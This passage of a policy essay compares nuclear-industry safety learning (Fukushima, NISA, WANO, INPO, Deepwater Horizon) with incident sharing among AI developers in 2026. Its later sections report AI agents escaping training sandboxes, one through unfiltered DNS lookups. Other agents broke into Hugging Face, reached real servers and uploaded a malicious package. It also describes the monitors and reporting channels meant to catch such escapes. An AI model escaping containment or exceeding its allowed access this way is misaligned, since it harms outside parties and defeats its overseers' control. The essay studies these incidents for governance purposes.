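The United States did not adopt filters even after Fukushima. The NRC's staff recommended them for reactors with the same small type of containment as Fukushima's, at $15 million to $20 million each, but the utilities objected and the commissioners voted against requiring them. In its analysis the staff had assumed that a release on Fukushima's scale would cause $2 billion of damage outside the plant. Japan's official estimate for the actual accident was about $125 billion by 2016.

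The third lesson came from the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. Section B.5.b of the order covered ways to keep cooling the core and the spent fuel, and to protect the containment, without the normal equipment. The NRC published little about these measures for security reasons, but it did tell Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), about them. The World Energy Council's *Fukushima fallout exacerbated by poor risk assessment and accident response* says NISA did not implement the measures. According to the Diet commission, NISA did not pass them on to TEPCO either.

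This warning therefore failed at the third step. The Diet commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident, which is plausible, since the crews were improvising with fire engines and car batteries. But the tsunami washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, so portable equipment would have helped only if TEPCO had stored it on higher ground. American experts disagree about how much B.5.b reduced the risk from a long power cut.

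The last warning came from TEPCO's own estimate of tsunami height. The plant had been licensed on the assumption that a tsunami would reach at most 3.1 metres, the height recorded on this coast after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 TEPCO voluntarily raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. That was 1.7 metres above the ground where the seawater pumps stood. NISA neither reviewed the calculation nor updated the licence.

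Over the following years, geologists found layers of sediment showing that huge tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. In 2008 TEPCO ran simulations that assumed larger earthquakes, including a repeat of the one in 869. Acton and Hibbs write that the simulations reportedly showed that a 9-metre tsunami could run up the slope at the plant to more than 15 metres. TEPCO doubted the results and planned to examine them further with the civil engineers' society. It told NISA about them on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, and by then had made no changes to the plant in response.

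TEPCO had good reason to check a surprising result, but it could have protected the generators in the meantime. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had similarly spent months on a reasonable question while operators kept using the old instructions.

### A shared interest in not acting

The Diet commission thought these failures had a common cause. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the utilities for expertise. For example, NISA told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence.

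Japanese rules required plants to survive a "short-term" loss of power. A senior industry executive told Acton and Hibbs that the companies took this to mean 30 minutes or less. American rules had required plants to plan for four to eight hours since 1988. Some European experts thought the Fukushima reactors would probably have met the American rule too, in which case copying that rule alone would not have saved them.

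The utilities and regulators had told the public that the plants were safe beyond doubt. This made improvements awkward, because each one could look like an admission that a plant had been unsafe and could help people who were suing to close it. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second government body that wrote safety guides, began to bring its emergency planning rules up to international standards. It worried that extra precautions would alarm people living near the plants, and it had not finished when the accident happened. TEPCO's managers kept a list of risks to the nuclear business that included losing public trust and having to run reactors less, but not a severe accident.

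Cost also affected safety decisions before the accident. After new earthquake guidelines came out in 2006, Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, told utilities to check their plants against them by June 2009. TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, moved its own deadline to January 2016 without asking, and NISA allowed it. In February 2011 NISA approved another ten years of operation for Unit 1, after a review that covered ageing parts but did not reconsider the tsunami risk.

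Japanese utilities depended on one another's safety as much as the American founders of INPO did, but they used their federation mainly to lobby against new rules. Their industry institute, founded in 2005, collected failure reports and sent out recommendations, but no Japanese regulator had given such an institute the kind of backing that helped INPO at Peach Bottom. The system let utilities argue that they had simply met the government's standards, according to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026).

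### What outside reviewers had said before 2011

In June 2007, an IAEA team led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, spent six days in Japan reviewing NISA. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) found that major accidents in Japan had led to better rules, but that events at foreign plants "have usually not led to countermeasures", a finding that closely fits the 2011 accident. The team recommended that NISA use its inspections to make sure utilities were learning from other plants, including foreign ones.

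The reviewers also noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand. The authorities thought preventive measures made the plants safe enough, so they left each utility to decide how to prepare for severe accidents. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to such accidents.

The team thought five other points deserved high priority. These concerned the division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, human factors, staffing, relations with the industry and NISA's own management. In the summary, the team praised NISA for investigating major events thoroughly. The reviewers also had the impression that NISA overruled the utilities instead of listening to them, almost the opposite of what the Diet commission found five years later.

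In 2007, an IAEA team judged that NISA was "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. After the accident, the Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) greatly overstated this advice, reporting that the IAEA had told Japan to make its regulator independent. The IAEA team had relied largely on interviews and material that its hosts supplied, while the Diet commission later had access to internal documents and months to study them.

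NISA did not have to follow any of the advice. The IAEA describes these missions as "neither an inspection nor an audit", and it sends a follow-up team only if the government asks for one. Japan had not asked by 2011. A Japanese regulator who worked with a later IAEA team told the Associated Press (2016) that the 2007 mission had also raised problems with inspections, and that Japan never acted on them.

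WANO's teams had also visited Fukushima Daiichi by the end of 2009, but their reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what they found. TEPCO was a prominent member of WANO. TEPCO's president, Shoh Nasu, had become president of WANO in 1991.

A WANO team would probably not have questioned how high the plant stood above the sea, because reviews did not yet cover design. It should have looked at how TEPCO used lessons from other plants. But George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, told students five months after the accident that 21 stations had gone longer than WANO's six-year target without a review, some of them for 10 to 13 years. He also said that about 30 reactors reported no events at all, and that 62% of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience WANO's members already had.

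In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, Felgate (2011) also asked whether operators should have been better prepared, and listed earlier floods, storms and earthquakes at nuclear plants, including Blayais and Madras. He left the question "Did WANO fail?" for his students to discuss. Judging by his figures, it had at least failed to get its members to use what they knew.

### Could TEPCO have foreseen it?

TEPCO said that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reported that the Diet commission rejected this claim and concluded that TEPCO and the regulators had known of the danger since 2006 and had deliberately put off dealing with it.

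TEPCO's claim is strongest for the earthquake. Government seismologists had expected a magnitude of about 7.5 off this part of the coast, and the actual earthquake released nearly 200 times as much energy. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2* records the view that this was an unprecedented event no one had anticipated. But it also says the safety equipment failed because designers had not considered natural events beyond the plant's design limits.

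A company could see that the plant was in danger without predicting this particular earthquake. If a huge tsunami strikes the region once in a thousand years, the chance of one during a plant's 40-year life is about 4%. Even if only one in ten of these tsunamis had been high enough to flood the generators, that hazard alone would have reached the international guideline's limit of one core damage accident per 10,000 years. TEPCO could reasonably have questioned how high the old tsunamis had been at the site, but it had little reason to doubt that the question was urgent.

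Acton and Hibbs say only that better methods "might" have predicted the wave, because warnings are much easier to pick out in hindsight. They are more confident that TEPCO could have protected the plant better by moving some generators uphill, putting others in watertight rooms or sealing the openings for pipes and cables. These measures do not require an exact forecast.

Before building the Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, Tohoku Electric moved the site to higher ground and further from the sea. One of its civil engineers, who knew the local history of tsunamis, had insisted on the move. The 2011 tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa, but the plant escaped serious damage.

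At Tokai-2, about 160 km south of Fukushima, the owner had been building a wall around the pits that held the plant's seawater pumps and sealing the pits against water. When the tsunami struck, workers had sealed one pit but not the other, which flooded, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. Without the work already done, it would almost certainly have lost all three.

Taiwan's Chinshan plant had reactors of nearly the same design as Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima. Its buildings stood 12 metres above the sea, so the Fukushima wave would have reached them too. But the plant also had gas turbine generators at 22 metres and water reservoirs at 62 metres.

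*The Fukushima Disaster and Japan's Nuclear Plant Vulnerability in Comparative Perspective* (Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti, 2013) compared the elevation, seawalls and backup generators of 89 coastal plants around the world. Japanese plants were relatively unprotected on average, but their protection varied widely, and older plants and those owned by the largest utilities tended to be the most exposed.

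This variation weakens one of the Diet commission's best-known claims. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He added that other Japanese in the same positions might well have done the same. But the people at Onagawa and Tokai-2 were also Japanese, and they had acted differently. Decisions within particular companies, and a regulator that let the companies make them, explain the difference better than national culture does. The United States also did without filtered vents, and the owner of its Davis-Besse plant also postponed an inspection.

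The commission may have been wrong about the earthquake too. It thought the shaking might have caused a small loss-of-coolant accident at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, and accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami too quickly. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found no sign that the earthquake had damaged the main safety equipment.

The IAEA largely agreed with the commission about the causes, though in milder words. It pointed to a widespread assumption in Japan that a nuclear accident on this scale was unthinkable. It also criticised TEPCO for taking no interim precautions after the tsunami calculations, and NISA for not requiring any. In an annex, *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the IAEA noted that its 2007 mission had commended Japan for updating that framework.

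Japanese courts have mostly sided with the government and the executives. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to one, that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. It reasoned that the tsunami was much larger than the one in the 2008 estimate and came from a different direction, so a seawall based on that estimate would probably not have kept it out.

A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025, finding that they did not have enough reason to foresee the tsunami. In a separate criminal case, courts acquitted three former executives of negligence in 2019 and 2023. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive.

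These rulings do not settle whether the accident was preventable. A criminal court decides whether particular people should have acted on the evidence they had, and the 2008 estimate was contested. In its 2022 ruling, the Supreme Court assumed that a seawall was the natural response. Sealed rooms, like those at Tokai-2, or a generator on higher ground could have worked even if the wave was bigger than forecast.

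### WANO's twelve projects

On 17 March 2011, six days after the accident began, WANO sent its members a report on it that asked them to check whether their plants could cope with floods, a long loss of power and accidents beyond their design. Every commercial operator replied except the two Fukushima plants. The gaps they reported included 218 involving equipment that was needed after an earthquake but not built to survive one, and 203 involving missing or outdated procedures. Many plants outside Japan therefore also had weaknesses that nobody had made them fix.

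The following month WANO set up a commission under Tom Mitchell, then head of Ontario Power Generation, and members unanimously approved its recommendations in October. Felgate (2012), in a later version of his talk, listed the 12 changes that followed.

| Aim | Changes |
|---|---|
| Cover more subjects | Emergency planning; severe accidents; storage of used fuel; some aspects of design |
| Make reviews stricter | A review every four years; a grade after each review; a review of each company's head office; rules on when other bodies' reviews can count |
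| Improve the organisation | Faster event reports; a joint emergency response; more openness; internal checks of WANO's own offices |

The grade resembles the one INPO gives. Peter Prozesky, who became WANO's chief executive in 2016, told Nuclear Engineering International that it goes to the member's chief executive and ranks the plant against the rest of the industry. WANO also added a follow-up visit two years after each review. According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, it planned to review every member company's headquarters within six years. This could matter a great deal, because the main problems at both Peach Bottom and TEPCO were at headquarters. According to Kearney's *WANO expands scope of activities* (2011), a reposted news item, the plan also included sanctions for members that did not comply. Outsiders cannot tell whether WANO has used them.

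By 2015 WANO had closed ten of the projects, and in 2019 Mitchell, by then its chairman, announced that it had completed all 12. In *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development*, Mitchell (2019) quoted Prozesky as saying that members had made about 6,000 safety improvements worldwide. That is a great deal of work, but the total doesn't show how much the risk fell, because a rewritten procedure and a new generator each count as one improvement.

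Prozesky, asked whether WANO would now catch the problems at Fukushima, said only that it would have "a better chance". That seems right. Reviewers now look at a plant's design information and emergency plans, so they would probably notice that the seawater pumps stood below the expected height of a tsunami. But according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO still does not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it. TEPCO also kept its 2008 tsunami estimate from its own regulator for almost three years, and might not have shown it to reviewers from other utilities.

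The shock of Fukushima did not guarantee safe operation or open reporting at other plants. In February 2012, 11 months after the accident, a mistake during refuelling at Kori in South Korea cut off Unit 1's outside power. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out for maintenance, so the plant had no alternating current for 12 minutes and the cooling water warmed from 37 to 58°C. The station manager hid the event from both the regulator and the company's head office.

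### Japan's new regulator and industry institute

Japan abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012 and replaced them with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the environment ministry. New rules in 2013 required utilities to prepare for severe accidents and much larger tsunamis. The rules applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Utilities also have to fit filtered vents. By von Hippel's figures, the upgrades required after Fukushima cost an average of about $640 million per reactor in Japan, $210 million in France and $40 million in the United States.

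Another IAEA team came in January 2016 and concluded that the NRA had "demonstrated independence and transparency" but needed more technical expertise, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). The reviewers also found that inspections were inflexible and that inspectors could not move freely around plants. This time Japan acted on the advice. Within days of the government receiving the report, the NRA decided to give inspectors more discretion and freer access, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. In January 2020 a follow-up team found that Japan had strengthened its inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

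The NRA has also confronted utilities in ways that NISA rarely did. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it lifted the ban at the end of 2023. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor building.

The utilities replaced their old institute in November 2012 with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, modelled on INPO. It reviews plants and reports to their chief executives. It started with leverage its predecessor lacked, because 48 Japanese reactors were shut down by August 2012 and their owners had to satisfy a tougher regulator before restarting them. Its reviews are confidential, like INPO's, so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding they are.

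In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident. The same month, Chubu Electric admitted that it might have misrepresented earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant, and the NRA halted its review. Chubu had been among the first utilities to respond to Fukushima, starting work on an 18-metre seawall at Hamaoka within weeks. The NRA had begun asking about the data because of a tip from an outside whistleblower, not because of the industry's own reviews.

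## What nuclear experience implies for learning among AI developers

AI developers now have near misses of their own. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Anthropic, another AI developer, found three escapes by its own models that summer. Whether AI companies could learn from one another as nuclear operators do depends largely on whether anyone can copy INPO. The oil industry had a chance to copy it after a disaster in 2010.

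### An INPO for the oil industry

On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, and 11 workers died. In a precursor eight months earlier, a well off Australia had blown out after its cement seal failed. Halliburton had cemented that well. It also cemented BP's, using a mixture that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

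In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling thought the oil companies should found a safety institute like INPO. An accident at one company had hurt them all, as the utilities had feared after Three Mile Island. The companies could easily afford an inspectorate, and the government could make membership a condition of the leases they needed to drill in federal waters.

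The commission also saw reasons not to copy INPO exactly. Utilities ran a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites, while oil companies ranged from large global companies to small independents and kept moving to new places with new equipment. Oil executives would want assurance that cooperating on safety could not expose them to antitrust suits. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that revealed their technology to competitors.

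The commission insisted that the institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied for the industry. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already meet. API had also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

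The oil industry built something narrower than INPO. In July 2010 four of the five largest companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company, with an initial $1 billion, to collect oil from blown-out wells up to 10,000 feet down. The commission objected that companies already drilled deeper than that, and that the equipment would not work if a rig collapsed on top of its well, as one had in the Gulf in 1979. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside API.

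Ellis, the former INPO president, doubted that other industries could copy INPO, because utilities compete little, share a technology and have no trade secrets. He also thought it mattered that a single accident had transformed their whole industry. The oil industry had a major accident too but lacked the other conditions, so a shock that frightens every chief executive does not seem to be enough. The government might have made up for the missing conditions by requiring companies to join a similar body to get leases, but it did not.

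### How AI developers compare with the utilities

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the attack on Hugging Face, and a new law would probably bind every developer. But a shared reputation did not prompt utilities to act until Three Mile Island, and AI companies, unlike utilities, can win a competitor's customers after an accident. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition is already weakening safety. Anthropic dropped a guarantee about new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead, and OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release.

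The small number of companies should help. Thomas expects a self-regulating body for AI to have perhaps a dozen members, about half as many as INPO, so the chief executives could all meet in person. But the companies would find it much harder to inspect each other. Two-thirds of an INPO team used to come from other utilities. In AI, those visitors would work for direct competitors and would see the training methods their own employers most want.

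INPO also had the backing of a regulator. Its warnings to Peach Bottom had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. No federal law in the United States requires a licence to train or release an AI model. The White House has a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it, Hiscott and colleagues reported in August. Voluntary self-policing has a poor record when the government reduces its oversight. The oil spill commission cited a 2004 programme under which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC ended it four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged their risks, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

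Utilities must stay in INPO to keep their mutual insurance, and AI developers have no comparable insurer. Thomas doubts that insurance could do much alone. The private pool covers a nuclear plant for only $500 million, less than the cover on a commercial aircraft, and the arrangement works because the NRC also oversees the plants. An AI company could never pay for a catastrophe it caused, so it has little reason to insure against the full damage. After decades of failure, insurers did reduce losses from cyberattacks, mostly by getting customers to adopt long-known precautions such as prompt software updates. They could perhaps get AI companies to take basic precautions too.

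Rivalry between states need not prevent cooperation on power plant safety. WANO's founders met in Moscow in 1989, and Russian operators have remained members during the war in Ukraine. Rivalry has always been a greater obstacle where weapons are involved. The 1986 notification treaty does not require states to report weapons accidents, and the Soviet ministry that hid the Leningrad accident also built nuclear weapons. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate, because a model that is good at writing software can also be good at attacking it.

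AI also changes much faster. A utility runs the same reactor for decades, so a lesson about a relief valve stays useful that long, and an inspection every two years is often enough. An AI company may train several generations of models in two years. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any run that trains their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. An outside inspectorate would have to work at about the pace of those runs.

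Trade secrets are the hardest condition to judge, because the value of safety information to a competitor ranges from almost nothing to a great deal. Two cases from autumn 2026 illustrate this range.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had already slowed model development once. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed this to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model might be dangerously good at hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its sandboxes, the closed environments where models train.

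On 20 September another agent got out of its sandbox. It was training on a task that involved finding information, and it first tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then reached a public chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that computers use to look up internet addresses, because the sandbox did not filter these lookups properly. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

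These details come from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), which the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 published four days after OpenAI's announcement. The article adds that OpenAI blocked the route at two separate layers and decided not to resume that training run. The company also paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), and resumed on 1 October.

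This is much better than the NRC's 1977 account of Davis-Besse, which described a faulty valve and left out what the operators had done. OpenAI explained how the agent escaped, so any developer could check the same day whether its own sandboxes had the same gap. Publishing caused OpenAI some embarrassment but gave away no technical advantage, because knowing about a bad DNS filter does not help anyone build a better model.

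The September escape also showed how little the August repairs had covered. Blocking the last escape route may leave the next one open, much as the oil companies' containment equipment suited a repeat of the Deepwater Horizon. In November OpenAI announced a more general remedy in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the main measures. Training now runs without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds. An alarm that reaches people after 18 minutes is quick by the standards of Three Mile Island, but an agent can do a great deal in that time, so the design of the system has to provide most of the protection, as it does with a runaway reactor.

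OpenAI wrote this account about itself, much as the Soviet delegation gave its own country's account of Chernobyl in Vienna in 1986. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left out anything important, but outsiders have no routine way to check. Also, no one visits other developers to ask whether they have tested their DNS filters.

### The redacted evidence about Anthropic

In the second case, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The rate of progress is a measure of risk because, if models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards ready.

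METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, they held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic let them use its models for free but did not pay them. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

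METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note on redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

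That is a serious reason. If the evidence showed which methods had doubled the pace, publishing it would help every rival speed up, and faster progress everywhere is the danger METR was trying to measure. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

INPO rarely faces this problem because the way a valve stuck has no commercial value, so it can take the plant's name off an event report and keep the lesson. In METR's case, the documents showing that progress had sped up were probably much the same ones that explained how to achieve it, so removing the secret also removed the evidence. AI developers could therefore share many of their failures as freely as utilities do, but they will be much more reluctant to share evidence of how capable their models are and how quickly they improve.

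METR's access was still valuable. In August Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had seen, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

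METR has been willing to criticise the companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few responses. But METR cannot make a company change anything, and it reviews companies only by invitation, so Anthropic could refuse it access next time.

The Peach Bottom case suggests a way to use evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, acted once people with power over its executives knew what INPO had found, without INPO having to publish its grade. A government body with power over AI developers could similarly read METR's full findings without passing them on to competitors.

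### Who learns about an AI incident in late 2026

Noticing a near miss should be easier in AI than in a reactor. Computers can record everything an agent does, while the only sign of the leak at Davis-Besse was rust in the air filters. Anthropic found its three escapes by reviewing records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. The outside companies running the tests had misconfigured their networks, which let the models reach real servers, and one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. According to 北京商报, two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

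The difficulty is sorting the records to find the incidents that matter to other companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six new incidents and begun to introduce an internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Far fewer reports overwhelmed WANO's staff.

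The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Thomas notes that every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs. The Forum cannot compel members to report anything, and it does not inspect them.

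California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition mostly requires that someone has already been hurt. State officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The 1986 nuclear notification treaty also leaves out near misses.

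The European Union (EU) has a wider reporting requirement. Its code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC likewise had a legal right to reports but no good way of turning them into warnings.

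| Channel | Noticing | Analysis | Telling other developers | Checking that they act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own publication | Depends on its monitoring | Mostly by the company itself | Anyone can read it | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Left to members | Left to members | Members only | Nobody |
| California's law | Mostly after serious harm | By the company | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 | Nobody |
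| EU rules | Companies must track serious incidents | By the company | Not routinely | Only at the company that reported |
| Outside review, as by METR | Sometimes finds what a company played down | Independent, if the company grants access | Whatever the company does not redact | Nobody |

None of these channels has anything like INPO's follow-up visits. The closest is a voluntary questionnaire in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of an initiative that the G7 governments began. It asks developers whether they use incident reports, including those that other organisations share. One company answered "yes" without giving examples, as Met Ed could have done before the 1979 accident.

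Governments also have some contact with one another through the institutes that several have founded to test advanced models. Ten of these institutes, including the American, British, Japanese and EU ones, formed an international network in November 2024, which has worked mainly on testing methods. The institutes sometimes find incidents as well, and GovAI lists government evaluators among those who have made recent incidents public.

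China was not a founding member of that network, and no Chinese company helped found the Frontier Model Forum. Chinese developers can therefore learn of American failures most dependably by reading about them. The article in 北京商报 gave engineers enough detail to start checking a sandbox for the same DNS fault. A channel limited to American companies would have informed fewer people without protecting anything valuable in this case.

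### Proposals for an AI counterpart to INPO

Several authors have proposed going beyond the existing channels. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a University of Oxford paper, argue for building on what companies already do. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and make five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Forum and two to national regulators. They mainly argue that voluntary initiatives have been key to safety in both industries because they use the companies' own expertise and money, and that such initiatives could reduce the risks of AI without burdening companies too much.

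The nuclear record only partly supports a purely voluntary body for AI developers. Utilities listened to INPO because the NRC and the insurer backed it, and a voluntary AI body would have INPO's methods without that pressure.

OpenAI favours starting with voluntary standards, and in September it promised to work on them with other developers "with or without government support". It later proposed shared limits on how far models may exceed human abilities, and every developer would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing. OpenAI also argues that a developer who holds back alone falls behind, which is a good reason to doubt that voluntary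 limits would last if one company refused them.

Thomas would solve this by making membership compulsory. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms must join and fund. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them and can ban them from trading, while the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change them. Congress would create a new agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum in the same way. Every company above some level of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join the Forum. Independent directors would sit on its board alongside company representatives, and members' fees would pay experts at market rates.

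This would deal with several of the problems that stopped the oil industry. A statute would let competitors agree on safety measures without risking an antitrust suit, and no company would lose customers by following rules that bind its rivals too. Minor rules could change immediately, which would help them keep up with the technology. Thomas admits that a dozen very influential members could dominate the body, and relies on independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervising agency willing to intervene to prevent this. The Forum would also need to avoid API's mistake of writing safety rules for an industry while lobbying on its behalf.

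A body that can fine its members might be worse at learning, however. Utility staff talk frankly to INPO partly because it keeps what they say out of lawsuits and public reports. An engineer at an AI company who expects a fine has a reason to describe an escape as a network fault. In the nuclear industry, the NRC punished violations while INPO heard most of the admissions of mistakes. Thomas's proposal would combine the two jobs in one organisation, as FINRA does.

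Other researchers would rely more on the government. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and compared four ways to protect AI developers from theft and sabotage. They gave government-enforced standards the highest ratings for security and compliance, but also rated them the heaviest burden on companies. They rated an industry-led certificate medium-low on both security and compliance, because companies could stay out and the standards might be kept weak to attract them. These ratings are consistent with the oil industry's experience, but they are judgements, not measurements, and they concern keeping intruders out rather than learning from accidents.

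GovAI's proposal comes closest to the way nuclear plants learn because it covers every step from noticing a problem to acting on it. It would require developers to report near misses, including those in training and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them and that the lessons reached other companies. The proposal also suggests testing legal protection for companies that come forward, to encourage early and candid reports. Governments could begin with existing laws instead of waiting for a new institution.

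A sceptic could reply that the nuclear comparison gives false confidence, because nuclear engineers know much more about how their accidents happen than AI developers do. An analyst who scores a near miss at a reactor can list what else would have had to fail to cause an accident, and how often each of those things fails. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI agent that reaches a chatbot through a DNS server, so nobody can say whether the event had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to serious harm or almost none. OpenAI calls safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power "an aspirational north star", since new and unexpected behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. A rule that requires reports of "serious" near misses will be hard to apply while nobody can measure how serious they are.

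This is a strong objection to using the nuclear industry's numbers, but a weaker one to copying its reporting. INPO began sorting events by judgement, and Dunn did not need to calculate a probability to see that the operators at Davis-Besse had made a dangerous mistake. The escapes of 2026 whose causes are public also came through ordinary faults, a poor DNS filter and a misconfigured test network. Such faults can persist from one model to the next, and companies can compare them much as utilities compare valves. Comparison is least useful for faults inside the models, such as a tendency to work around restrictions, which may take a different form in each new generation.
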